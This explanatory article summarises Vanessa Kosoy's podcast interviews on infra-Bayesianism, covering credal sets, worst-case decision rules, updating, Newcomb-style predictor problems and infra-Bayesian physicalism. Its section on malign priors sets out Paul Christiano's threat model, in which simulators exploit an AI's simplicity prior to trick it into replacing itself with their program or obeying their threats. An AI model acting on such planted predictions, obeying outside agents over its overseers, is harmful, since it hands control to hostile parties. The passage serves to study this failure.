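# Vanessa Kosoy's AXRP interviews on infra-Bayesianism and infra-Bayesian physicalism

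## The two interviews and why they replace single probabilities with sets

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complex for any of its hypotheses to describe exactly. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy developed it with Alexander Appel, who writes online as "Diffractor", and explained it in two interviews on AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast. The host, Daniel Filan, first spoke to her about the basic theory on 10 March 2021. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, released on 5 April 2022, he asked her about its extension to agents that are part of the universe they reason about. Kosoy was then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and had worked in software engineering for more than 15 years. She has since become a doctoral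 student at the Technion in Israel and joined two research organisations, CORAL as research lead and ALTER as director of AI research.

Both interviews rely on long mathematical posts on the forum LessWrong. The index page for these posts, *Infra-Bayesianism*, dates the start of the main series to 26 August 2020 and the post on physicalism to 30 November 2021. Kosoy and Appel's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* credits Kosoy with originating almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel with writing everything up and fleshing out the proofs.

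### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a collection of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic account of what the agent might observe, and a prior, which weights them by how credible they seem before any evidence. Each observation then moves weight towards the hypotheses that gave it a higher probability. The most ambitious prior of this kind is the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and which no computer can calculate exactly. It covers every hypothesis that a computer program could generate and favours short programs, halving the weight for each extra bit of length.

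If the true environment is among the hypotheses and has any nonzero weight, the agent's predictions converge to the truth. For agents that also act and collect rewards, mathematicians can often prove a regret bound, a limit on how much reward the agent loses compared with one that knew the right hypothesis from the start. Non-realizability means that the true environment is not among the hypotheses. Kosoy told Filan that virtually all theoretical work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such agents, had assumed that this does not happen. Kosoy wants provable guarantees about AI systems, so she cannot make that assumption.

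Her main reason for thinking the assumption false is that "the agent just is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent does, but a world that contains the agent takes at least as much. Self-prediction also leads to a paradox, because an agent that could read a perfect forecast of its own choice could do the opposite. Modeling other agents raises the same difficulty. A powerful agent can hold an exact model of a weaker one, but two agents of equal power usually cannot hold exact models of each other. MIRI researchers had found a way around this with "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about machines that may consult the same device. Kosoy called the solution fragile because the agents must agree beforehand on which oracle and which kind of prior to use.

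A wrong set of hypotheses sometimes does very little harm, but it can also mislead an agent forever. Brittany Gelb's introduction to the theory, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers an agent that assumes a sequence comes from flips of a coin with unknown bias, and estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). If heads and tails in fact alternate, the estimate settles at one half, which is the best that this agent's hypotheses allow. But if the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the estimate swings between roughly one third and two thirds forever. At the end of every run it favors the outcome that just occurred, although the next run consists entirely of the other outcome.

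A reader of that essay doubted that an agent must be able to simulate a thing to learn it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of its largest group of mutually connected points or the size of its largest group of mutually unconnected ones. Both sizes are generally infeasible to compute for large networks. Yet one query is enough to identify the function, because for a network in which every point connects to every other, the first function returns the number of points and the second returns 1. The reply under the essay was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody will find a practical, learnable collection of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the real universe. That seems right, though it is a judgement of plausibility, not a theorem.

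### Sets of distributions and the worst case within them

Kosoy's remedy comes from imprecise probability, a field that economists and decision theorists already used. Each hypothesis becomes a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions ("convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member). When there are only two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as Kosoy's example of 0.3 to 0.45. The agent doesn't choose a single probability from the interval or assign weights to the values in it. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

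To choose under such uncertainty, the agent uses maximin, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility. With Kosoy's interval, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens is worth 30 cents to the agent, the lowest expected payout in the set. By the same rule, a ticket that pays $1 if the event does not happen is worth 55 cents. The two values add up to 85 cents, whereas a Bayesian's would add up to a dollar. The 15-cent difference is the width of the interval, which represents the agent's uncertainty about the probability.

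Above the level of single hypotheses the agent remains a Bayesian, with a prior over credal sets. Write ζ(i) for the prior weight of hypothesis i, Cᵢ for its credal set, and E(U; μ, π) for the expected utility of following policy π if the distribution μ is the true one. The value of the policy is then

V(π) = Σᵢ ζ(i) · min { E(U; μ, π) : μ in Cᵢ }

so the agent takes the lowest expected utility within each set and averages those minima by prior weight. The posts give the name "Murphy" to an imagined adversary who picks the worst member of each set, but Murphy is only a figure of speech for the "min" in the formula. The gain is a guarantee. As Kosoy put it to Filan, the truth only has to lie somewhere inside the set for the agent to be sure of at least the minimum. (The full theory replaces credal sets with a more general object, the infradistribution, so that the agent can revise its beliefs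 consistently.)

### A sequence of bits

Kosoy's standard illustration is an endless sequence of bits in which half the bits follow a rule and the other half follow no pattern the agent can describe. The labels "odd" and "even" switch partway through the transcript, so here the even bits are the ones that follow the rule, and each pair is an odd bit followed by an even one. The numbers below illustrate her point but do not come from the interviews.

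Suppose every bit is 0 and a Bayesian agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under H1, even bits are always 0 and odd bits are 1 with probability 0.9. Under H2, all bits are flips of a fair coin. H1 is exactly right about the even bits but badly wrong about the odd ones. Each pair of zeros has probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 under H1 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under H2, so each pair multiplies the odds in favour of H2 by 2.5. After ten pairs, H2 leads by about 9,500 to 1. The agent has now seen ten even bits, all of them 0, yet it puts the chance that the next even bit is 0 at about one half. Even if the agent had started with 99 percent on H1, H2 would now lead by about 96 to 1.

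We can instead replace H1 with the credal set C of all distributions under which every even-numbered bit is certain to be 0. Whatever the odd-numbered bits turn out to be, C contains a distribution that fits them, so only a 1 in an even-numbered position can refute C.

The difference in behaviour shows up in betting. Suppose the agent can bet on any bit, winning 90 cents if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong, and that C and H2 have equal weight. The best policy is to bet that each even bit is 0 until one of them is 1, and never to bet on the odd bits. If C holds, this policy earns 90 cents a pair, while any bet on an odd bit would lose $1 in the worst case. If H2 holds, the policy loses about 10 cents in total on average, because a fair coin soon produces a 1 and the betting stops. Over ten pairs, the policy's value is ½ × $9.00 − ½ × $0.10 = $4.45. The Bayesian with H1 and H2 refuses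 the even-bit bets from the third pair onwards, and so gives up winnings that are guaranteed if C holds.

In the second interview, Filan asked why an agent shouldn't average over the set and stay an ordinary Bayesian. Kosoy answered that it is unclear what such an average means in an infinite-dimensional space, and that any average is again a single distribution, with guarantees only if reality matches the prior. The simplest average of C makes the even bits 0 and the odd bits fair coins. It gives each pair of zeros a probability of 0.5 and easily beats H2. But it also assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits, so a hypothesis that predicts those bits better can beat it even if it predicts the even bits worse. For example, a hypothesis under which odd bits are always 0 and even bits are 0 with probability 0.6 gives each pair of zeros a probability of 0.6. After fifty such pairs, its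 likelihood is about 9,100 times as high as the average's, and the agent is left with 60 percent confidence that the next even bit will be 0, even though even bits are always 0.

Sets can support learning as well as caution. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, a forerunner of the theory, Kosoy (2017) proved that for any countable list of convex sets there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to every set on the list that contains the truth. The construction resembles a betting market in which each set has gamblers who would profit if the forecasts strayed from it while it contained the truth. The forecaster chooses prices at which the gamblers as a group cannot make a net profit. The proof ignores how much computation this takes and covers only prediction. Kosoy noted that an existing online learning technique called "sleeping experts" already handles examples like this one when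 the task is only to guess the next bit.

### Does the ideal Bayesian fail too?

A prior with only two hypotheses is very poor, and a defender of Bayesianism will ask for a richer one. Kosoy described a more general problem in the first interview: "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". If the odd bits are uncomputable, no computable hypothesis describes the whole sequence, so the Solomonoff prior contains no true hypothesis. The prior might still predict the even bits correctly, and listeners argued over this point in *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an online discussion of the episode.

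One participant thought the Solomonoff prior could learn that every even bit is 0, because a program that prints 0 in the even places and stores only the odd bits is shorter than one that stores every bit. Someone else agreed that it "can probably get that", but not more general relations between bits. After a further challenge, the first participant conceded that once a program has stored the odd bits seen so far, the rule "even bits are 0 forever" hardly looks simpler than "even bits are 0 until the list runs out, and 1 after that".

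The concession was premature, because *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) had already settled the matter for one version of the prior. Solomonoff's raw probabilities for the next bit add up to less than 1, because some programs halt or loop without printing anything more. Normalisation rescales them to add up to 1. The paper proves that the normalised prior learns every computable sub-pattern. If some program that always halts picks out infinitely many places and predicts the bit there correctly every time, the prior's probability for those bits tends to 1, whatever the rest of the sequence is. Kosoy's even zeros are a case of this. The proof also suggests what went wrong in the discussion. A program can copy arbitrary odd bits from its input as it runs, without encoding how many there will be, but a program that breaks the pattern at a certain point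 has to encode where that point is, and the combined weight of such programs becomes negligible.

Without normalisation, the prior can fail. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence in which every even bit copies the odd bit before it, but the unnormalised probability of the correct even bit does not converge to 1. Their counterexample does not show that the prior fails on a sequence of constant zeros.

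They left open whether the result extends to patterns that are themselves random, such as a biased coin in the even places. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved that it does for a variant of the prior built on reflective oracles. The proof constructs a hypothesis that matches the partial pattern where the pattern applies and the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. In the reflective setting, this is one of the predictor's hypotheses, and the predictor can never do much worse than any of them. The result also covers patterns that only confine a probability to an interval, which comes close to learning a credal set by Bayesian means.

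The bit sequence is a counterexample to priors like the one made of H1 and H2, not to Bayesianism in general. Those priors are much closer than the Solomonoff prior to what a real machine could run. No computer can run the ideal predictors that succeed on the sequence, and the theorems about them apply to predicting a sequence they only observe, not to acting in a world that reacts. Kosoy's case for sets is therefore strongest for agents that have limited computing power and must act.

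### Objections to planning for the worst

One reader of the posts objected to maximin on the grounds that, in the worst case, he would have a stroke in the next few seconds and die, and he did not choose his policies on that basis. Kosoy replied that the minimum applies only within each hypothesis. The prior still ranges over many hypotheses, some of which limit the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that one of these is true, so it assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

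Another reader brought up a meteor that might come through the ceiling during a game of chance. In the reply under the introduction by Diffractor and Vanessa, the agent gives 95 percent to "the game works as normal" and 5 percent to "anything could happen". Under the second hypothesis the worst case is death whatever the agent does, so that hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every policy and doesn't affect the choice between them. The reader objected that some actions keep a little value even then, such as saying tearful goodbyes. The answer was that the agent might still take a small precaution, such as calling one's parents, but not one that gave up much value in the normal game, which has 95 percent of the weight. This works only because the agent assigns ordinary probabilities to the two hypotheses. The reply conceded that an agent with Knightian uncertainty about whether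 the meteor is coming at all would spend its time on goodbyes. The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on which uncertainties go into the prior and which go into the sets, and the formula for V(π) does not specify that.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory for his Alignment Newsletter, asked why the worst case should have special standing. As far as he could tell, best-case reasoning would give the same results if one adjusted the rest of the theory to match. Kosoy answered that worst-case reasoning provides a guarantee that best-case reasoning lacks. If the truth satisfies one of the agent's hypotheses, and the agent can learn them, then in the long run it gets at least the minimum for that hypothesis. Shah accepted this but had a second worry, about the odd bits. If the agent suspects that they lean slightly towards 1, ordinary risk aversion would suggest a small bet, whereas complete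 Knightian uncertainty would rule out any bet. The reply was that the agent can hold both hypotheses, one with a lean and one without, and will probably bet now and then and stop if it keeps losing.

The oldest objection to departing from Bayesian probability is the Dutch book, a series of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. In the listeners' discussion, *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, the reply was that an infra-Bayesian often behaves exactly like some Bayesian. If the agent has random bits that its environment cannot predict, maximin is the equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game against Murphy, which makes it a Bayesian's best response to Murphy's strategy. Diffractor and Vanessa don't assume this private source of randomness in their formalism because they consider the assumption too narrow, so the defence doesn't apply to the whole theory.

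Gelb's essay, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, directs the charge at Bayesians instead. In its example, a powerful predictor named Omega has two yes-or-no questions, with either answer equally likely for each, and asks only one of them. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer has no influence on the facts, so he expects to profit and takes the bet. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask him one that he will get wrong. If Omega always does so, his expected result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475 a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, includes every possible way for Omega to choose the question in her credal set. Her worst-case expected result is negative if she bets and zero if she refuses, so she refuses. Bob could also avoid the loss by adopting a model in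 which the question he gets depends on the answer he is going to give. The essay calls that an odd causal structure, although it would be accurate in this example.

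## How an infra-Bayesian agent updates and deals with predictors

An agent that uses maximin could work out its entire policy before it observes anything and then follow it. Deciding one step at a time and updating beliefs along the way is usually easier. Bayesians can do this safely because Bayes' rule is dynamically consistent, meaning that after learning something, the agent still wants to do what it had planned to do in that case. The obvious way to extend the rule to a credal set is to update each distribution separately, but this breaks dynamic consistency.

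### A plan that the agent abandons halfway

Diffractor and Vanessa show the problem with a game about a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 if it doesn't. In the REVERSE HEADS environment, it earns 0.5 whatever it says when the coin lands tails, but when the coin lands heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in. Before the toss, two natural policies have these expected rewards:

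| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Maximin therefore favors always saying "tails". (The two remaining deterministic policies guarantee 0.25 and 0. An agent with a private source of randomness could guarantee 0.625, but the theory doesn't assume that it has one.)

Now the coin lands heads. This had a probability of one half in both environments, so updating each one separately leaves both in the set. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Each answer has a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to stick to its plan.

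The agent has forgotten what its plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That branch contributed ½ × 1 = 0.5 to the plan's expected reward in COPY and ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these amounts restored, and the rewards on the heads branch weighted by one half, the comparison is

"heads": min(0.5 + 0.5, 0 + 0.25) = 0.25

"tails": min(0 + 0.5, 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.5

so "tails" wins again, with the same values as before the toss.

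One reader of the posts asked why the earlier self's judgment should prevail when the later self has seen how the coin landed. The reply was that the same question applies to Bayesians, because their priors are also subjective and nothing forces today's beliefs to follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule. A learning agent has a practical reason to stay consistent. Regret bounds measure its performance from the standpoint of its prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them has to keep that standpoint.

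### What the agent has to remember

To update in this way, the agent needs a set of pairs (m, b) instead of a set of probability distributions. Here m is a measure, meaning a probability distribution multiplied by a scale factor, and b is a constant. If f gives the reward for each outcome, the pair has the value m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of m(x)f(x) over all outcomes x. An infradistribution is a closed convex set of such pairs that meets some further technical conditions. Its value for f is the lowest value that any pair in the set gives.

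The scale factor is the probability that each distribution gave to what the agent has seen. Suppose one distribution gave an observation a probability of 50 percent and another gave it 1 percent. Updating each distribution separately would ignore this difference, but scaling alone would be worse. If the reward is 1 in every case, the scaled values are 0.5 and 0.01, so the minimum falls on the distribution that predicted the observation badly. Adding the constants for the branches that did not occur, 0.5 and 0.99, brings both values back to 1.

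Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update as

(m, b) → (mL, b + m((1 − L)g))

Here L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, and g is the reward that the agent's policy earns over a whole history. The measure keeps only the branch that occurred, and the expected reward from the other branches is added to the constant. The agent then rescales the values so that a reward of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere is worth 1. In the coin game this turns 0.25 and 0.5 into 0 and 0.5, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If the set has only one minimal pair, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

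Because g appears in the formula, the update depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would do in situations that did not arise. Suppose the agent had committed to saying "heads" whenever the coin landed tails. The constants would then be 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. After seeing heads, the agent should say "heads", because the worst case is 0.25, compared with 0 for saying "tails". Or suppose that REVERSE HEADS gave a utility of 1 instead of 0.5 on tails. An agent that planned to say "tails" there would have constants of 0.5 and 0.5, and after seeing heads it would be indifferent. So two agents with the same prior and evidence can end up with different infradistributions because their utility functions differ, whereas two Bayesian agents with the same prior and evidence always end up with the same posterior.

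Filan asked Kosoy how this would apply to someone who converted to infra-Bayesianism in middle age. Her intuition was that converts should choose as if they had been infra-Bayesians since birth, treating their earlier choices as a fixed constraint. But the rule doesn't tell the agent how to compute the utility of the branches that did not occur, as *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) points out.

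Infradistributions can also be described without pairs, in an equivalent way that Kosoy finds more elegant. A probability distribution can be treated as a function that takes rewards and returns their expected value, and this function is linear. An infradistribution gives a value that is monotone (better rewards never lower it) and concave (a mixture of two gambles is worth at least the average of their separate values). The two tickets in the earlier betting example show the concavity. Separately they are worth 30 and 55 cents, an average of 42.5 cents, but half of each ticket pays 50 cents for certain, so the mixture is worth 50 cents. Conversely, every monotone concave function that satisfies some continuity and scaling conditions comes from a set of pairs. In the simplest case, with a single possible outcome, adamShimi pictures the function as a hill-shaped curve and the pairs as the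 straight lines that lie on or above it.

In the second interview, Kosoy told Filan that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent update rule, expressed as partial orders over policies. She claimed as new the formulation in terms of sets of pairs and concave functions, the combination with regret bounds and other parts of reinforcement learning theory, and the application to problems involving predictors.

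Aryal and colleagues wrote the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent and, in one experiment, compared it with Bayesian agents. The agent chooses repeatedly between two gambles, and in "risky" worlds the one that pays more often also carries a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, the same as for a Bayesian who knew that percentage, while a Bayesian who thought only 1 percent were risky had a median regret of about 610. But when 99 percent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it with a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a correctly informed Bayesian. Whether the infra-Bayesian agent is the better choice here therefore depends on how likely the Bayesian's prior is to be badly wrong.

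### Three games with a predictor

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor called Omega, which is never wrong about the agent, offers the agent two boxes. One visibly contains $1,000. The other is closed, and contains $1 million if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, recommends taking both boxes because the money is already in place. An agent that follows this advice gets $1,000, while one that takes only the closed box gets $1 million.

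Evidential decision theory judges an action by the outcomes it is evidence for, so it recommends taking one box. Kosoy does not settle for it because it fails on other problems, such as XOR blackmail, which *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* works through. A house has a 1 percent chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1 million. A blackmailer who knows the truth and can predict the owner sends a letter only if there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because once the letter arrives, payment is evidence that the house has no termites. But paying does nothing about termites. An owner who would pay on receiving the letter loses $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for one who would refuse.

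In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100 = $499,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. But once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses it $100, so both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing.

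Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends the policy that looked best before any observation, which is the right choice in all three games. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes two ways this differs from ordinary decision-making. The agent chooses a rule for responding to observations instead of a single action, and it makes that choice without conditioning on what it has observed. Kosoy told Filan that nobody had fully formalized UDT before infra-Bayesianism.

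### The Nirvana trick

The usual hypotheses in reinforcement learning describe how an environment responds to actions, so they can't directly express that Omega predicts the agent's policy. Infra-Bayesianism handles this by creating a separate environment for each prediction Omega might have made and putting them all into one set. In Newcomb's problem, using this set alone leads to the wrong choice. If the agent takes one box, the worst case is that Omega predicted two and the agent gets $0, while taking both boxes guarantees $1,000.

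The Nirvana trick changes the payoff wherever the prediction turns out to be false. In those cases the agent goes to "Nirvana", a state of infinite reward:

| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A false prediction can no longer be the worst case, so the agent plans as if Omega will be right and takes one box. Kosoy pointed out that the agent will never see anything that contradicts this strange belief, because a perfect predictor is never wrong.

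To handle counterfactual mugging, the agent needs both the trick and the constant b. Suppose the coin has landed heads. If Omega expected payment, it would have handed over $1 million on tails, so b is $500,000. If it expected refusal, b is 0. The trick makes any action Omega didn't expect worth infinitely much, so the worst case for each action is that Omega expected it. In that case paying is worth $500,000 − $50 = $499,950 and refusing is worth 0, so the agent pays. Without the constants, the worst cases would be −$100 and 0, and the agent would keep its money, as naive updating recommends.

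With an infinite reward, the Nirvana trick works only for policies that do not randomize. An agent that randomizes between its actions will sometimes contradict any definite prediction, and even a small chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. Diffractor and Vanessa also proposed a milder version, in which Nirvana gives a reward of 1 at every later step. This version fits learning theory better but covers fewer problems.

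Filan said that the infinite utility seemed like "kind of a hack", and Kosoy agreed that she had first introduced it ad hoc. She and Appel later found a more natural version. If the theory allows empty sets of distributions, an empty set can represent an impossible event, and the minimum over an empty set is infinity by mathematical convention. A false prediction then leads to the empty set. A later comment on the introduction by Diffractor and Vanessa says that the trick now "pops straight out when you make all the math as elegant as possible". This answers the charge of inelegance well, but some hypothesis in the agent's prior still has to treat false predictions as impossible.

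Another reader suspected that the trick was just evidential decision theory with zero probability assigned to worlds where Omega errs. According to the reply, the two match exactly in Newcomb's problem but differ in counterfactual mugging, where an evidential agent that has seen heads refuses to pay.

### A prediction that is never tested

The trick can fail if the agent can see into both boxes. In one version of this transparent Newcomb problem, Omega fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box after seeing it full. An agent that would do this always finds the box full and gets $1 million.

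But in one environment, Omega wrongly predicts that this agent would take both boxes, and leaves the second box empty. The agent then never faces a full box, so nothing shows the prediction to be false. The agent therefore never reaches Nirvana, and this environment remains a possible worst case. Whatever the agent plans to do on seeing a full box, it can guarantee at most the $1,000 it gets by taking both boxes when the second is empty, so it is indifferent between the plan that would earn $1 million and one that would earn $1,000. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* adds that, under every policy, the agent learns to expect an empty box.

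The method works if Omega's decision depends instead on what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. Suppose Omega leaves the box empty only if it predicts that the agent would then take both boxes. If Omega wrongly predicts this of an agent that would take only the empty box, it has to show the agent the empty box, and the agent's choice then disproves the prediction. The best policy is to take only that box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, so the agent always finds it full and leaves with $1,001,000.

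Kosoy and Appel call the condition that separates these cases pseudo-causality. It requires that outcomes not depend on what the agent would do in situations of probability zero. Formally, there must be an optimal policy π* such that any policy that agrees with π* on all of its own possible histories is also optimal. The full-box version violates this. An agent that would take both boxes whether the second is full or empty only ever sees it empty, and gets $1,000. An optimal policy can also prescribe taking both boxes when the second is empty, yet it gets $1 million.

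One response is to treat pseudo-causality as a standard of fairness. No decision theory can succeed in every imaginable problem, because someone can always invent an Omega that punishes agents for using that theory. Perhaps it is also unfair to punish an agent for what it would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. Kosoy told Filan that this standard might be good enough, but she wasn't sure.

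She also described two repairs. One assigns infinitesimal probabilities to situations that never arise, which makes the mathematics much more complicated. The other adds noise. If Omega sometimes fills the box regardless of its prediction, the agent will sometimes face a full box and can prove a false prediction wrong. The agent can also create the noise itself by occasionally doing the opposite of what it intended, as long as Omega must predict the intention before it knows whether the action will flip. Kosoy thought the noise might be justified because learning algorithms often need some random exploration anyway. But she called both methods "a little hacky" and saw no deep philosophical reason for adding noise.

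The noise is realistic in one respect, since no actual predictor is perfect. adamShimi notes that the transparent problem satisfies pseudo-causality when prediction is imperfect, because the box then has some chance of being full and some chance of being empty.

How much noise helps depends on how the theory treats a contradiction. If a contradiction counts as an infinite reward, any chance of exposing a false prediction is enough. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses a later version of the theory, in which a contradiction counts only as the best possible finite outcome. In a single round, this leaves the agent indifferent about what to do with a full box, even with noise. Repeating the game solves this. If the box is full by accident 1 percent of the time, an Omega that keeps making the same false prediction has about a 37 percent chance of avoiding exposure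 for 100 rounds, and about a 0.004 percent chance for 1,000. Over enough rounds, the agent does best to take one box when it is full, and its average loss approaches the lowest possible.

### How many of the paradoxes the theory solves

Early in the first interview, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes", and soon softened this to "at least a very large class of those problems". Near the end, she stated a narrower result. If the agent repeatedly faces a finite, pseudo-causal problem of this kind and its prior contains the relevant hypothesis, its payoff converges to that of the UDT policy.

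These conditions exclude many cases. Kosoy's guarantee is about what an agent eventually learns to do, but philosophers usually pose Newcomb's problem as a single choice. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the prior contains no hypothesis with a predictor in it. For a variant of counterfactual mugging in which a pseudorandom calculation replaces the coin, Kosoy relied on an extension of the theory that gives the agent a computer on which to run programs. Her approach does explain how an agent might discover that it is dealing with a predictor, whereas the usual treatments give the agent a causal diagram of the problem.

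*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* later made this result more precise. It gives a general recipe for turning Newcombian problems into infra-Bayesian models, and proves that if a problem is pseudo-causal, the best achievable loss in the model converges to the best achievable loss in the problem itself. The recipe yields the right policy for Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail, counterfactual mugging and the empty-box version of the transparent problem, but still fails on the full-box version without noise. The post describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, a relative of UDT that gets all of these examples right, but notes that the infra-Bayesian version can run as code in a learning agent.

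Aryal and colleagues have run such code on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the open box, $10 or nothing in the closed one, and a fallible predictor. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. Their agent switched between two boxes and one at that point. They gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent that ranked whole policies by expected reward would have chosen the same way. The experiment doesn't test Kosoy's convergence result, which is about agents that start without this knowledge.

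## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: an agent that looks for itself in the universe

The agents described so far stand outside their environments, receiving observations and sending out actions across a fixed boundary. Kosoy calls such agents Cartesian. A real AI system is a physical object that somebody built and that can break or change, but a Cartesian agent cannot represent these facts about itself. Researchers at MIRI called the problem of learning about the world while being part of it "naturalized induction". In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) proposed the solution that Kosoy explained in the second interview.

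### Bridge rules and the towel over the camera

A Cartesian agent's hypotheses have to predict its own observations. The laws of physics describe fields and particles, not the pixels of one particular camera, so the agent must add bridge rules, which translate a description of physics into what it observes. The laws may be short, but Kosoy called the translation "monstrous", and Kosoy and Appel suspect that it takes more bits to write down than the laws do. An agent whose prior favors simple hypotheses therefore gives the true hypothesis very little weight at the start.

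According to the paper, this can do far more harm to practical algorithms than to an agent with the Solomonoff prior, which needs only about a thousand bits' worth of wrong predictions to learn a thousand-bit rule. For example, an agent that has to guess a password, and finds out only whether each whole guess is right, needs time that grows exponentially with the password's length.

Bridge rules also distort what the agent finds plausible. Throwing a towel over an AI's camera turns every pixel black. The agent may consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, then changes. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis, but it is only slightly more complex than the correct one, because "all pixels black" is a simple event in terms of the agent's observations. If the exception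 took 10 extra bits to state, the hypothesis would start with about a thousandth of the correct one's weight, and nothing the agent saw before the towel landed could reduce that share.

A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count a theory's explanation of how the agent came to exist as evidence for that theory. People do count such an explanation as evidence for evolution, and then use the theory to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria.

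### Why a simulation could look likelier than reality

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how somebody might exploit bridge rules, in an argument about what he called malign priors. Kosoy told Filan that the argument "triggers the absurdity heuristic really hard", but that she found it more convincing the more she thought about it.

The inhabitants of a universe with simple laws might want to influence ours. They could work out that someone here is building a powerful AI with a simplicity prior, simulate what the AI will see, and write the result into an easily described part of their world, such as the spins of certain electrons. The AI could then explain its observations either by our physics with long bridge rules or by the simulators' physics with a short rule for reading the spins. If the simulation hypothesis were 100 bits shorter overall, the prior would make it 2^100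 (about 10^30) times more likely. The AI's past observations couldn't correct this, because the simulation would reproduce them exactly.

The simulators can then choose when to make their simulation differ from reality. They might lead the AI to expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a program they designed, and something horrible if it doesn't. The prediction will soon prove false, but by then the AI will have replaced itself. An AI that only makes forecasts would still be dangerous, because one false forecast could lead people to do something irreversible. Filan pointed out that an AI that acts might never discover the deception. If the simulators threaten it with disaster for any disobedience, it will always obey and never test the threat.

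Kosoy uses the 100 bits as an illustration, not an estimate. For the argument to work, the bits saved on bridge rules must exceed the bits needed to specify the simulators' universe and the place where they write their results. The AI must also understand the simulators well enough to predict what they want. The argument shows how a simplicity prior could go badly wrong, but not how likely this is.

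### Which programs is the universe running?

A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe without reference to any observer, using two sets, Φ and Γ. Φ is the set of possible physical states, where a "state" can be a whole history of the universe, and each hypothesis may use its own Φ. Γ is the set of possible assignments of outputs to programs. A program that tests whether 13,872,901,381 is prime outputs "yes" under some assignments in Γ and "no" under others, although only one answer is correct. The assignments also give outputs to programs that never halt, which does no harm because nothing the agent observes could contradict those outputs.

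The hypothesis, Θ, is a joint belief over Φ × Γ, expressed as a convex set similar to a credal set. It has to be joint because physics and computation depend on each other. For example, if a working computer runs a program, the number on its screen is the program's output. The agent starts with a simplicity prior over many possible connections of this kind and learns from evidence, so it doesn't need to know them in advance. Kosoy and Appel did not define that prior explicitly.

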